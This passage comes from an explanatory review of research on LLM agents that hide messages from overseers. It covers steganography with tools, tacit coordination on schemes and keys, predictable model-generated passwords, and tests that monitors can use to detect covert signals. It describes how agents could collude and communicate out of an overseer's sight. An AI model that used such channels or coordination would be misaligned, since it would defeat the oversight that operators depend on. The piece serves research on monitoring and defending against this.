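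*NEST* (2026) is more cautious about a related ability, hiding steps of reasoning in ordinary text. It found that leading models managed only the simplest forms, in toy tasks that involved counting. It concluded in February 2026 that it wasn't yet necessary to monitor agents for hidden messages, although their abilities were improving.

Two later papers suggest that advice is out of date. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with ordinary tools can already build working systems for hidden messages, and that the main remaining obstacle is agreeing on a compatible scheme, key and settings. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some pairs of current models can develop a covert channel through repeated interaction, while other models largely fail.

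The evidence is strongest for the compromised sampler, where working software exists and the model needs no special ability. Tool-using agents have built a channel when researchers asked them to. Models can also signal through wording under favourable conditions, but the evidence doesn't establish how often deployed models do this unprompted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes threats such as collusion between agents as "severely under-studied".

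### Agreeing on a scheme without contact

Two models that have never communicated face a coordination problem that the economist Thomas Schelling described for people. Suppose two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices match 1% of the time, but people do better because they pick numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. Researchers call such choices focal points, or Schelling points.

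Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on games of this kind. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

coordination = Σ m(m − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of players, m is the number who chose a particular answer, and the sum covers all answers. If six of ten players choose "1" and four choose "50", the result is (30 + 12)/90, or 47%.

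The models often matched or beat human players. Their advantage was largest when the instructions only asked players to pick an answer, because people's preferences differ more than models' do. The advantage shrank when the instructions asked players to coordinate, and people did clearly better on one of the two sets of questions. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families.

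More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote a longer justification and then chose the first option in a randomly shuffled list. Choosing the first option only works if the other player gets the options in the same order.

Two models must make several matching choices to use a hidden-message scheme. If they had a 56% chance of matching on each of five independent settings, they would match on all five only about 6% of the time. Real choices aren't fully independent, since one well-known method may determine several settings at once. But two models can choose the same general method and still fail to read each other's messages because one setting differs.

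A secret key is harder to agree on than a method. If two models can independently arrive at the same key, an overseer who can run one of them may be able to guess it too. Suppose a model chooses key i with probability pᵢ. Two copies then match with probability Σpᵢ². The overseer's best guess is the most likely key, with probability p_max. Since no pᵢ is larger than p_max, and the probabilities add up to 1,

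Σpᵢ² ≤ p_max

The overseer's first guess therefore succeeds at least as often as the two models match. This also holds for two different models, as long as the overseer can run either of them. It doesn't hold if the models share information the overseer lacks, such as a file or an earlier conversation, so a monitor should receive the same information as the agents it watches.

Even with public-key methods, the sender has to get the receiver's public key and both must use the same method, so they still need some prior contact or a shared source.

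### What predictable passwords reveal

Passwords are a good test of whether models can choose a secret at random. The AI security company Irregular asked several models for passwords, each time in a new conversation. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports that in 50 attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords and gave one of them 18 times.

Aharon and colleagues' formula gives about a 13% chance that two of these attempts match. An overseer who guessed the most common password would be right 36% of the time. The passwords are predictable enough for two copies of the model to sometimes agree, but an overseer is more likely to guess a copy's password, which illustrates the limit above.

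A truly random password of this length would have about 98 bits of entropy, but Irregular estimates that Claude's have about 27. That estimate is probably too high, because it adds up the entropy at each position and ignores how each character helps predict the next. For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the model's token probabilities and estimated about 20 bits instead of 120. No two of the published lists for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash share a password, which fits Aharon and colleagues' finding that models coordinate best within one family.

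Guo and colleagues found similar biases when they asked six models for random strings of 16 characters. All six failed a test of whether they used the 95 available characters equally often. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94. With 16,000 characters from each model, the test can detect small biases, so a failure alone doesn't mean anyone could guess a whole string.

These biases come from the models' probabilities, not from the random number generator. If a model gives one character a probability of 99%, even a perfect generator will select it 99% of the time. A predictable password is therefore no evidence that the provider's seed is weak, and a stronger generator wouldn't make the password less predictable. It also doesn't show that models are trying to coordinate, since the same training data and parameters would produce matching answers anyway.

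The bias also depends on the task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models favoured ±3 and ±7 when choosing a whole number between −10 and 10, but most chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly. Some models behaved almost randomly in one language and very predictably in another.

Tools largely remove the limitation. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that strong models can produce fairly good random numbers by using tools or by working through a generator's steps in their reasoning. Irregular found that coding agents could easily call a secure generator, but small changes in the request affected whether they did. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically used a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password but not when asked to "suggest" one.

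When two models try to communicate, a secure generator gives the sender a key that nobody else can guess, including the receiver. The key still has to reach the receiver, and an operator can look for that exchange.

### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that the capability is growing quickly. In 2024, GPT-4 had difficulty coordinating on anything beyond a simple scheme. By late 2026, small, inexpensive models could hide and recover messages when given a rule to follow, and tool-using agents could build systems that no model could have run unaided two years earlier. Larger models may do better still, and one success could be enough to leak a password.

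The other reading is that many tests do the hard parts of coordinating for the models. In Tailor and colleagues' experiments, the models didn't have to decide to communicate, choose a message or agree on a rule. The scores also measured only whether a message got through, not whether an overseer would have noticed it. Comparing these scores with the 2024 results is misleading, because GPT-4's 56% was for agreeing on a scheme, while the newer models were given one.

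Models have become better at hidden communication, particularly with tools, so providers shouldn't assume it is too difficult for them. But a high recovery rate when models are given a rule doesn't show that two deployed models would communicate secretly, so it shouldn't be used to estimate that risk.

Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by repeating the same test with one form of help removed each time. They could first withhold the shared rule, then the instruction to hide anything, and finally use models from different developers with no common history. If success stayed high, the growing-capability reading would be much stronger. If success fell sharply without the shared rule, the need to agree on a rule beforehand would be the main safeguard, and operators should focus on preventing agents from exchanging schemes and keys.

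Such tests also need a way to recognise a message whose form nobody knows. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much more useful a text is to someone who can decode it than to someone who can't. Suppose a sender knows which of two suppliers won a contract and writes a market report that shouldn't reveal the winner. If ordinary readers guess correctly 50% of the time and one particular model does so 90% of the time, the report probably contains information that the model can read and the others can't. Unlike older definitions, this method doesn't need a sample of known innocent text for comparison.

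The receiver might have learned the answer elsewhere, so the tester should also give it a report written when the other supplier had won. If the receiver's guess changes with the report, the report carries the information.

Because a provider controls the draw, it can run a further test by generating the market report many times with different seeds, first with one winner in the sender's private information and then with the other. If "overcast" appears in 30% of the reports in both cases, the word carries no information about the winner. If it appears in 30% with one winner and 95% with the other, the model's probabilities depend on the secret, and the provider has found a possible signal without knowing the code. The test works only for secrets that the provider thinks to vary, and a model that recognised the test could behave differently.
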